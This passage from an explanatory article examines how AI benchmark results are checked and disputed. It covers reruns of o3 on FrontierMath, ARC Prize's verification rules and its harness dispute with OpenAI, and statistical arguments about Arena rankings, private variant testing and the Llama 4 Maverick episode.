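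Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness, given the model more computing time, or tested it on different problems. The different problems can't explain the whole gap. Epoch's private set contained 290 of the 300 problems in the main collection, and o3 solved 10% of them, or 29. Even if OpenAI's 180 problems came from the same collection and included all 29, plus the ten public problems that Epoch left out, and o3 solved those ten as well, it would have scored only 39 out of 180, or about 22%. Such a lucky selection is hardly credible, so the model or its settings must account for most of the difference.

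There is good evidence that both the model and its computing power changed between OpenAI's December preview of o3 and the release. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, and that the preview had used more computing power than the released version offered. It had also adapted the released model for chat and other products. Candid.Technology reported that Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had made it "more cost efficient" and more useful in general. When ARC Prize tested the preview on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, it scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% without the limit. The released o3 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI said it had trained the preview on part of that benchmark, which may have contributed to the drop, but that training doesn't explain the 12 points the preview gained from computing power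 alone.

More attempts can also raise a score. Epoch AI pooled 127 FrontierMath runs by various models, counted a problem as solved if any run had solved it, and got 165 out of 290, or 57%. OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to show how many attempts produced its 25% score. Its December announcement also included a much lower score for o3, at or below 10%, which is close to what Epoch later found. The test had errors too, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) corrected them in 42% of the problems.

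Epoch's result shows that customers could not buy a model that scored 25% under Epoch's conditions. The result doesn't rule out that OpenAI got 25% with the December model, which nobody outside the company can rerun. Epoch was also still using the smaller token budget in April 2025, which may have lowered the released o3's score.

### Why a failed rerun proves less

A successful rerun needs only one setup that works. A failed one may mean that the claim is false, or that the tester had a bad copy, a poor prompt or too small a budget, or that the model refused to answer some of the questions. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a rerun fails 30% of the time when the claim is true, because of problems like these, and 95% of the time when it is false. A success is then 14 times as likely if the claim is true (70% against 5%), while a failure is only about three times as likely if the claim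 is false (95% against 30%).

Several failures add up to strong evidence if the testers work independently. With the same numbers, three independent failures are about 32 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. But the people who first tested Reflection 70B had all downloaded the same files, so a single bad upload could have caused all their failures. The evidence against Shumer's claim became much stronger when later uploads failed too.

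A failure is more informative when the developer has published the model's weights with checksums (or at least its exact version name), along with the prompts and logs, because a competent tester will then seldom fail by accident. If the chance of an accidental failure in the example falls from 30% to 5%, a single failure becomes 19 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. Logs help even when the weights stay secret, because a reader can see whether the model gave wrong answers, ran out of tokens or lost its connection.

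Many reruns confirm the published result, though they attract less attention. Epoch AI took the top model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published scores on GPQA Diamond with its own. Llama 4 Maverick was an obvious model to suspect, because Meta had entered a different variant of it on a public leaderboard earlier in 2025. Meta reported 69.8% and Epoch got 67%, a gap of 2.8 points, or one standard error. Grok 4 scored 87% in Epoch's test, against the 87.5% that xAI had published. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic exaggeration was rare, at least on this benchmark.

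Epoch's test could have missed a small exaggeration of Maverick's score, because only a gap of more than about 5.5 points would have stood out. Seven of the eight published scores came from the developers, and six of those were slightly higher than Epoch's, which might mean that developers choose somewhat favourable settings. But an article on Nexairi reports that a 2026 rerun of OpenAI's smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 91.7% on AIME 2025, above the 90.4% OpenAI had reported, and came within 0.3 points of OpenAI's scores on a programming test.

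An independent tester who reproduces a reported score exactly still can't rule out contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers to a public test like GPQA Diamond will get the same high score when the test is rerun.

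## Testing on hidden questions and agreeing on the settings

A model can't have memorised questions that its developer never saw, so testers who worry about contamination keep some questions hidden. The ARC Prize Foundation bases its whole verification procedure on this idea. But only the foundation can run the hidden questions, so everyone else has to accept the settings it picks. In July 2026 OpenAI argued that those settings had severely limited its model's performance, and by September the foundation had changed how it reports scores.

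### What the puzzles ask

The foundation has released three versions of its test. In ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for instance by filling in every enclosed shape. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people spend about 30 seconds on a puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds on one in ARC-AGI-2.

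ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The easy first level works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

The scoring rewards efficiency. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a typical successful human needed by the number the model took, then squares the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, which add up to 15. A model that finishes only the first three levels, taking twice as many actions as the human on each, therefore gets 25% of 6/15, or 10%, for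 the game.

This makes the scores easy to misread. A model that scores 7.8% hasn't necessarily beaten 7.8% of the games. Most people would score well below 100%, even though the foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### How the foundation tests a model

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 private ones that ARC Prize reserves for its competition. Before ARC Prize sends a provider any hidden question, the provider must agree to *zero data retention*, which means keeping no copy. ARC Prize concedes that some questions may still leak over time, so it also releases a new version of the test roughly once a year.

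A company's model normally qualifies for testing only if its API earns more than $10 million a month. The foundation reasons that a company with so many customers is under pressure to make its model generally useful, so it is less likely to tune the model for one set of puzzles. The rule keeps out startups that sell only a puzzle solver, but it does little to stop a rich company from also training on puzzles. OpenAI, for example, trained its preview of o3 on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

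Small teams instead submit their work to the Community Leaderboard, and the foundation's board picks a few exceptional entries to verify. The team must publish everything needed to run the system, which has to finish in under 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000. Staff read the code to make sure it doesn't record the puzzles or send them to an unknown service. Then they open the team's notebook on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, swap the public puzzles for semi-private ones and start the run. If the program then needs manual repairs, the foundation may reject it. For a new high score, the foundation refunds up to $2,500 of the cost.

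Counting only one run saves money and limits how often the hidden questions are sent outside the foundation, but it makes the score depend more on luck. Each of the 55 semi-private games is worth 1.8 points, so when Anthropic's Opus 4.8 took the record in June 2026 with 1.5%, its score was worth less than one complete game. The foundation also tells providers not to expect repeated tests while they develop a model. If a company could submit twenty drafts and announce the best result, luck would account for part of that score.

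A provider can't hold back a bad score for long unless it decides not to release the model. The foundation publishes results within 30 days of a model's release, or within 30 days of finishing the test if the model is already public. It can remove the results of anyone who breaks the rules and bar them from future tests, permanently if necessary. Three academics review the policy but not individual results, and staff with a personal interest in a company must stay out of decisions about it.

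### Comparing public and hidden scores

When an outside team submits a program, the foundation compares its score on the public questions with its score on the hidden, semi-private ones. A program that has learned the public answers should do much worse on the hidden questions. The foundation accepts a gap of up to 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

Two results from 2024 illustrate the ARC-AGI-1 limit. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* lists an entry by Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at Redwood Research, who had GPT-4o write many small programs for each puzzle and kept the most promising. The entry scored 42% on the public puzzles and 43% on the semi-private ones, which is well within the limit. The program that won the first ARC competition in 2020, known as icecuber, scored 39% on the public puzzles and 17% on the semi-private ones,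 and that 22-point gap is far outside the limit.

Icecuber's 22-point gap is too large to be luck, because with 400 public puzzles and 100 semi-private ones, the standard error of the gap is only about 4.5 points. The foundation suggested that solvers might have been overfitted to the public examples, or that the public puzzles might be easier. Easier puzzles can't fully explain the gap, because Greenblatt's entry did equally well on both sets. Icecuber's semi-private score was also close to the roughly 20% it had scored on the private puzzles in the 2020 competition.

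A fixed limit in percentage points is lenient towards low-scoring systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 21% to 14% and GPT-4o from 9% to 5%. Both pass, although GPT-4o lost nearly half its score.

The ARC-AGI-2 limit has the opposite problem. ARC Prize tested more than 400 people to match the difficulty of its three 120-puzzle evaluation sets, and it expects an honest system's scores on them to differ by less than one point. But if each set were a random draw and an honest system solved half the puzzles, the gap between its scores on two sets would have a standard error of about 6.5 points, and it would exceed the 3-point limit more often than not. Matching the sets reduces this random variation, though probably not by enough to make 3 points a comfortable margin.

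The foundation has contradicted itself about which ARC-AGI-3 games are harder. Its testing policy justifies the 15-point limit on the grounds that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones, but its technical report describes the public games as easier. The scores support the technical report. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 4.9% for that model on the public games and about 1.5% on the semi-private ones, and attributes the gap to the easier public set. At such low scores the limit rules out almost nothing, since a program that scored 14% on the public games and zero on the semi-private ones would pass.

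The foundation gave the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games mechanics that mostly don't appear in the public ones. This weakens the comparison between their scores, but the foundation had a good reason. Secrecy stops a model from memorising answers, but a developer can still generate millions of similar puzzles and train on those. The foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, perhaps unintentionally. Its prompt presents the grids as numbers and mentions neither colours nor the name of the test, yet Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3)" in its reasoning, using the colour code from the published puzzles. Such training would raise public and semi-private scores together, so comparing them couldn't detect it.

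### A score that held and an explanation that didn't

In June 2025 Sapient, a research company in Singapore, published a paper on its Hierarchical Reasoning Model. The company claimed that the model scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 with 27 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, after training on about 1,000 puzzles. It attributed the score to the model's brain-inspired design, in which a slow planning module directs a fast one that carries out the work. Posts about the paper drew more than four million views.

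The foundation ran the model on its semi-private puzzles that August. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32%, at a total cost of $148.50. The 9-point gap was just inside the limit, and the foundation called it "on the high side of normal variation". It would have expected around 10% or less from a model overfitted to the public puzzles. The foundation judged that it had approximately reproduced the claim, so it upheld the score. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 the model got 2%, which the foundation didn't count as meaningful progress.

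The foundation then looked for the cause of the score by running *ablations*, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributed. It swapped the two-module design for an ordinary transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with the same number of parameters. Without any tuning, the transformer scored within about 5 points of the original design. The original used more computing power, which may explain some of the difference.

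The model revises its answer several times by feeding it back into itself. The paper had described this feature only briefly, but it mattered far more. Adding a single round of revision raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. The revisions helped mostly during training. A model trained with many rounds scored over 15 points higher even when it had to answer in one pass.

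The foundation also cut the training data to the 400 puzzles used for the evaluation, and the model still scored 31%. It had seen only the worked examples in those puzzles and never the answers it had to produce, so this wasn't cheating. But the result means that the model learned mainly from the puzzles it was tested on and carried over little from others. It can't attempt a puzzle that was absent from its training.

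Checking only the 41% would have left Sapient's explanation untested, and that explanation had made the paper famous. The foundation says it went further than usual because the approach was so popular and so new.

### A game player without a memory

When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best commercial model scored 0.5%. The foundation said its official leaderboard would use no harness, meaning no helper software beyond a minimal loop that shows the model the game and carries out its moves. Every model would get the same short prompt and no tools.

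The foundation had first tested the alternative by hiring researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games, then trying them on the full public set. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that a harness built for particular games doesn't help with unfamiliar ones, and that such scores measure the engineers' intelligence as well as the model's. But neither game in this example was among the three targets, so it shows that the harness helped unevenly, not that it helped only with games the researchers had seen.

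Even with a minimal loop, the foundation had to decide what a model could remember between moves. Its software discarded a model's private reasoning after each move but carried its visible replies forward. A model that explained its reasoning in its replies could therefore use that reasoning on the next turn, while one that reasoned privately and replied only with a move had to start its reasoning over.

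The foundation noticed part of this problem before OpenAI complained. On 1 June it announced that GPT and Gemini models, unlike others, would not "think out loud" in their replies and often returned only a move. It rewrote the prompt to state plainly that models' replies would be carried forward. It didn't retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in July with the new prompt, a record that lasted about two weeks. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% for Anthropic's next model, which was tested at only one effort level because time was short.

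OpenAI published its own experiment on 29 July, in which it changed two settings. The first, *retained reasoning*, kept the model's private reasoning in the conversation, so the model could use the reasoning behind its last move when choosing the next. The second, *compaction*, had the model summarise older material and continue from the summary when a game grew too long to process at once. The foundation's software had instead deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, including whatever the model had discovered early in the game. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool.

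The two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. The comparison is fair because both runs used the same model and the same 25 public games, but OpenAI ran it itself, on games that anyone can study in advance.

Comparing 38.3% with the official 7.8% is misleading because the scores come from different settings and different games, and the public games are easier. The model already scored 13.3% on the public games before OpenAI changed the settings, so the settings don't account for the whole gap. If the new settings had helped by the same proportion on the semi-private games, the model would have scored about 22% there, but this is only a guess because OpenAI couldn't run those games.

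The Decoder reported that OpenAI's model had beaten Opus 5 by 38.3% to 30.2%. This comparison has the same flaw, because Opus 5 earned its verified score on the hidden games. On the rough estimate above, GPT-5.6 Sol would still have been behind. Opus 5 also had plenty of room to improve. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims it reached 99.95% with Opus 5 and its general-purpose harness. That was presumably on the public games, where a high score proves little because the foundation itself distributes a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

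ARC Prize first replied that it uses one standard setup, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. François Chollet accepted general-purpose settings if the provider offered them to all its API customers, but he ruled out any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He admitted that there is "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought it tolerable if they report the settings and the cost clearly. He also said the foundation had already discussed compaction with OpenAI at length.

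### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

In September the foundation tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways on the semi-private games. Its *standard harness* lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. Its *provider adapter* uses the provider's own memory features, which for OpenAI are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize published a score and a cost for each level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers:

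| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

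Memory mattered far more than effort. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort and no adapter. The scores with the adapter differ by at most 3.2 points, or less than two games, so a single run can't show that "high" is better than "max".

One of the standard harness scores looks wrong, because Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but a likely reason is that the standard harness keeps a model's replies and discards its private thinking. With private thinking switched off, a model has to do any thinking in its reply, so the harness keeps it. At low effort, the model may do a little thinking in private, which the harness discards. If that is right, a model's score on the standard harness depends partly on where it writes its thoughts.

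The foundation now reports both kinds of result with labels, but many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected this error in the outlet's own coverage. With the standard harness for both models, the score still rose sharply, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

### Whose settings should count

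The foundation's best reason for a uniform harness is that it wants to measure the model. If each company brings its own software, a higher score may only reflect better engineers or more time spent on the games. The foundation also believes that an artificial general intelligence should manage with the standard harness, because it shouldn't need outside help with a new task. The foundation's human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

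But the human testers could remember from one move to the next why they had pressed a key. The foundation's stated aim is to give people and machines the same test. By that standard, letting a model keep its reasoning between moves brings it closer to the human conditions, and it gives the model no hint about any game.

OpenAI's main argument was that it trains and sells its models to keep their reasoning, so a test that deletes the reasoning measures a product few customers use. This is convincing for anyone deciding which model to buy, but weaker for comparing companies, because each provider's features work differently and outsiders can't see inside them. A company could also add an API feature that happens to suit the games and call it general-purpose. Chollet's requirement that every customer can use the feature makes this harder, though it wouldn't reveal whether the company designed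 the feature with the benchmark in mind.

The uniform harness was also less neutral than it looked. Identical software treats models equally only if they use it in similar ways, and the foundation had found in June that GPT and Gemini models used it differently. The Decoder also asked whether the foundation had reached OpenAI's model through an older type of connection that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

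Chollet's reply did concede, as The Decoder said, that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage, but "correction" describes the outcome better. The foundation had begun to fix the same fault eight weeks before OpenAI's post. In its technical report, it had also predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would move behind companies' APIs, where the foundation's rules already allowed them. It didn't withdraw the 7.8%, which remains an accurate score for the standard harness. Its own tests of Astra, on games that OpenAI couldn't choose, confirmed that the settings make a very large difference.

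ARC Prize did give up its March promise of an official leaderboard with no harness. By September, after a provider had complained in public, it was publishing scores that depended on a provider's memory features. The new labels are also missing from its general results table, which lists GPT-6 at 99.95% and GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in the same column without naming a harness. The first figure evidently comes from the provider adapter and the second from the standard harness, so readers of the table will make the same comparison that TNW had to correct. The table has no second score for GPT-5.6, and how well that model would have done on the hidden games with its memory intact is still disputed.

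### The $10,000 limit

All twelve Astra runs in the table exceeded the foundation's limit of $10,000 per run. The best standard run cost $26,098, and all twelve together cost about $358,500.

The foundation introduced the limit in 2024 as part of the test itself, because it wanted to reward efficiency and someone with enough computing power could solve the early puzzles by trying vast numbers of possible rules. TBPN Digest (2026), summarising an interview with Mike Knoop, the foundation's other co-founder, gives a similar reason, that the cap stops companies from using massive amounts of computing power on the benchmark. The o3 preview received two scores on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* presents only the lower score as within the limit, and reports the higher one separately because that run used 172 times as much computing.

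ARC-AGI-3 made the $10,000 limit hard to keep, because a game can take hundreds of moves and the model has to read a long history before each one. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level, but it admitted in June that Opus 4.8 had still gone over $10,000, and said it would set a firm maximum for each game. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the official test of GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, a month later, cost close to $20,000. In September, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still had a note saying it shows only systems costing less than $10,000.

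The foundation gives no reason for the overrun in its Astra results. It may now treat $10,000 as a limit on its own spending. It calculates costs at retail prices and accepts free API credits from AI companies, so a run listed at $26,098 may have cost it much less. But the policy doesn't make that exception. The foundation may also have decided it couldn't leave out the most important model of the year. That would be understandable, but then it should have changed the rule.

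The expense weakens any claim about efficiency, though it doesn't make Astra's scores wrong. The standard run cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 per game, and the best adapter run cost about $342 per game. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. The limit still applies to the small teams that submit their own programs, so a team whose system costs $12,000 to run doesn't qualify for verification.

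## Ranking models by public votes

The tests described so far all need an answer key. Nobody can write one for a wedding speech or a friendly explanation of a tax form, so Arena ranks models by its visitors' votes. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high Arena ranking that belonged to a model nobody could download. Weeks later, researchers accused Arena of favouring the largest companies.

### From votes to ratings

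On Arena, a visitor types a question, and two randomly chosen models answer it anonymously. The visitor picks the better answer or calls a tie. Arena discards the vote if an answer reveals which model wrote it. By May 2025, according to Arena, people had cast more than three million votes on over 400 public models.

Ranking by simple win rates would be unfair, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would win more often. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking players by their match results. It gives each model a rating R, so that the chance of model A beating model B is

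P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A computer then finds the ratings that make the recorded votes as likely as possible. Arena treats a tie as half a win and half a loss (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*). Only the differences between ratings matter, so Arena fixed one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and rated the others relative to it.

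If A leads B by 20 points, the exponent is −20/400, or −0.05. Ten to that power is 0.891, and 1/1.891 is 0.529, so A should win about 53% of comparisons. Few users would notice the difference. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time, and a 400-point lead means 91%.

Small leads take many votes to establish. A rating based on n votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. Arena would need about 1,200 head-to-head votes between two models to distinguish a 20-point lead from a tie.

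The formula also lets Arena rank models that voters have never compared directly. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A should beat C 69% of the time. This assumes that models differ along a single scale of quality. A model that writes good code and bad poems doesn't fit that assumption, and its rating depends on how many visitors ask for poems.

Voters may also prefer a long answer with plenty of formatting, whatever it contains. Arena therefore adjusts its ratings for length and style. Suppose, as an invented example, that the longer of two equally good answers wins 55% of the time. A model that always wrote more than its opponents would then gain 35 unearned points, which the adjustment would remove. But a longer answer is sometimes better because it is more complete, and a statistical correction can't easily distinguish that from a preference for length alone.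 The correction also accounts only for the features of style that someone has thought to measure.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that new biases keep turning up. In August 2025 Arena found that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, and went back to the plain formula for that ranking. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to the formula for each of these two biases.

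### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, Maverick ranked second on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's announcement, quoted by the blog thezvi, credited the result to an "experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". (Arena originally used the Elo chess rating system, and people still call its ratings Elo.) Malik (2025), in *Meta Fudging Facts Again. This time about AI*, pointed out that Meta had optimised this version for conversation and that it wasn't the version Meta released, and called the episode "smoke and mirrors". According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users quickly noticed that the released model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style that voters had seen.

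Arena responded within days. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it announced the public release of more than 2,000 of the comparisons. Arena wrote that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Arena promised to tighten its policy and added the released model to the site. By 12 April that model ranked 32nd, according to an update to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* noted that it ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

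Arena narrowed Meta's claim. The claim was accurate, since an experimental version did score 1417, but many readers wrongly took it to mean that they could download the second-best model in the world.

Maverick's fall of thirty places was less serious than it sounds. The Decoder cautioned that the gaps between models were often marginal, and that some older Qwen 2.5 models ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The released Maverick also did roughly as well on GPQA Diamond, a science test, as Meta had said when Epoch AI reran it. The case is still strong evidence that a developer can tune a model to please voters, but the two versions may have differed in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from emojis and friendliness.

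### "The Leaderboard Illusion" and Arena's reply

At the end of that April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) argued that Maverick's experimental version was one of many. The researchers used Arena's published votes and statistics, along with about 197,000 conversations that the site had sent to models from Cohere, a company that competes on Arena. From January to March 2025, they also collected their own comparisons, in which they asked each anonymous model who had made it.

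The researchers attributed 27 of these models on the main leaderboard to Meta, ten to Google and one to Reka, a small startup, based on the models' answers about who made them. Including Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images, Meta's total was 43. Such answers can be wrong, so the researchers counted only consistent ones and warned that some attributions might still be mistaken. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed several other figures but not this one.

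#### Who could test in private

"The Leaderboard Illusion" accused Arena of letting a few preferred companies test many versions of their models privately and publish only the best. It found no private models from academic laboratories. Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many as it liked if Arena had the capacity. It said large companies submitted more models because they built more. Arena also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January, two to three times as many as it had tested for xAI or OpenAI.

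The Cohere figure weakens the charge of favouritism, although the researchers had submitted some of those models for their study. In the same reply, Arena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer could test several variants. This suggests the existing policy didn't make that clear, so a small laboratory could easily have missed the opportunity.

#### Who received the votes and the questions

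The researchers estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data from Arena and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. On their busiest days, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in 34% of the comparisons that the researchers collected, while the highest rate for a Reka model was 3.3%. These daily rates are rough, since GPT-4.5's came from only 100 comparisons, but the gap is far too large to be luck. Arena agreed that it showed the best models more often, and said it did so to give visitors a better experience. This is a reasonable way to run a website, but it also lets the leading companies see more of the questions on which voters will judge their next models.

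The paper found that 205 of 243 public models hardly ever appeared on Arena any more, although it listed only 47 as retired. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly.

The two sides also disagreed about what share of the leaderboard's models were open. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and gave its own figure of 40.9%. The difference comes largely from definitions. The researchers called a model open source only if it had a permissive licence. They put models such as Llama and Gemma, which anyone can download under more restrictive terms, in a separate open-weight group. Arena counted both groups, so its figure is more useful to a reader who wants to know what share of the models can be downloaded.

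#### Whether Arena's data helps a model win

About 7% of the questions that visitors sent to Cohere's models in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January. To test whether a developer could benefit from this, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on data that was 0%, 30% or 70% Arena conversations. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users, with GPT-4o as the judge. Against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. The paper's "112%" gain is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%.

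Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result wasn't reliable evidence about Arena. The researchers defended their use of ArenaHard by citing a 98.6% correlation between its scores and Arena's rankings. A correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that a model trained on this kind of question would gain as much with human voters. The experiment also didn't test training on ordinary chats from elsewhere, which might have helped nearly as much. It does show that training on Arena's questions helps a model with similar questions.

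The NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper keeps the main accusations but changes the abstract. The new abstract attributes the 112% to ArenaHard, where an earlier one said "on the arena distribution", and it no longer names the companies. It says one provider tested 27 private variants "before making one model public at the second position", which is misleading because the model in second place wasn't the one Meta released.

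### How much a developer gains by choosing its best score

The sharpest disagreement was over how much private testing raises a developer's score. In the paper's simulation, a developer that tested ten variants and published the best gained about 100 points. Arena said in its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation didn't use the Bradley–Terry model and that its result depended entirely on how different the researchers assumed the variants would be. Arena estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

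Suppose first that all the variants are equally good. Each one's score equals the true rating plus a random error with standard error σ. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and the developer always publishes the highest score, that score will on average be too high by these amounts:

| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score | In points, with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
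| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 9.8 |
| 27 | 2.0σ | 12.7 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 14.3 |

The paper's appendix gives 17.7 points for 50 identical variants, using an approximation that overestimates the figure for so few variants. Arena's figure of 11 points is a little low. The two sides were only a few points apart on this narrow question.

If the winning variant is tested again and rated only on the new votes, its rating will be right on average. The developer picked it partly because its first voters happened to like it, but the new voters don't know about that choice, so their errors are as likely to be negative as positive. If Arena instead adds the new votes to the old ones, the error shrinks gradually. With 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, 60% of the error would remain, or about 7.6 points if the developer had tested 27 variants.

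The researchers tested this on the real site by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Arena gave the scores as 1069 and 1054 and objected that the paper had omitted the margins of error, which were 27 points for the first and about 20 for the second. If those are ordinary 95% margins, the standard errors are about 14 and 10, and the gap is less than one standard error of the difference. Arena was right that the scores agreed within the margin of error, but a company that published only the higher-scoring copy would still have gained four places without improving its model. With errors that large, choosing the best of 27 identical copies would add about 24 points, roughly twice the figure in the table.

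Real variants differ in quality, which explains most of the gap between 11 points and 100. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The best score will be about 42 points above the average variant. About 38 of those points are a real advantage that would survive a retest, and about 4 are luck. To get 100 points from ten variants, the researchers must have assumed a standard deviation of about 65 points, but they gave no measurements to support a figure that large. They entered two different versions of Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1097 and 1059.

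Arena argued that finding a developer's best model is part of a benchmark's job. The Decoder reported that Arena called it "a positive thing" if testing helped models suit millions of people's preferences. Customers do benefit if the company releases the model that won. But testing many versions is less fair to a rival that enters one model and never learns which of its versions voters would have preferred. The paper was wrong to treat all of the gain in score from this testing as a statistical error, but it was right that the gain goes to whoever can test the most.

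By the same calculation, luck in choosing among 27 variants might have added 13 to 24 points to Maverick's score. That could explain a difference of a few places but hardly thirty, so voters probably did prefer the experimental version.

### Close races and rigged votes

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes someone would have to delete to put a different model first. They took two closely ranked models, estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between them, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings. In a set of about 50,000 votes from Arena, removing two, or 0.003%, changed the leader.

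A single vote can have this much influence because the formula changes ratings most when a result is unexpected. If a model is expected to beat a weak opponent 90% of the time, a loss lowers its rating nine times as much as a win raises it.

The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers deliberately looked for the most damaging votes, and a lead that depends on two votes is close to a tie anyway. A reader who treats models with overlapping margins of error as equal is unlikely to be misled by two odd votes. The greater risk comes from headlines about who is "number one". Rankings based on MT-bench, a smaller test in which experts judged answers to carefully written questions, were noticeably steadier. Using AI judges instead of people made no consistent difference.

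In July 2025 Arena changed its calculation to give more weight to rare comparisons. This makes the ratings fairer to models with few votes but widens the margins of error. Arena told readers to expect more ties.

Someone could also rig the votes, since developers gain publicity from a high rank and people bet money on which company will lead. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that raising a model by one place would take more than 10,000 votes near the bottom of the ranking and more than 20,000 near the top. Any one model appears in only about 1% of comparisons, so most of a cheat's effort would be wasted. Min and colleagues found a more efficient strategy that improved a model's rank with only hundreds of votes. In one simulation, it raised Microsoft's Phi-3-small by 15 places, while about 27,000 ordinary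 votes raised it by one.

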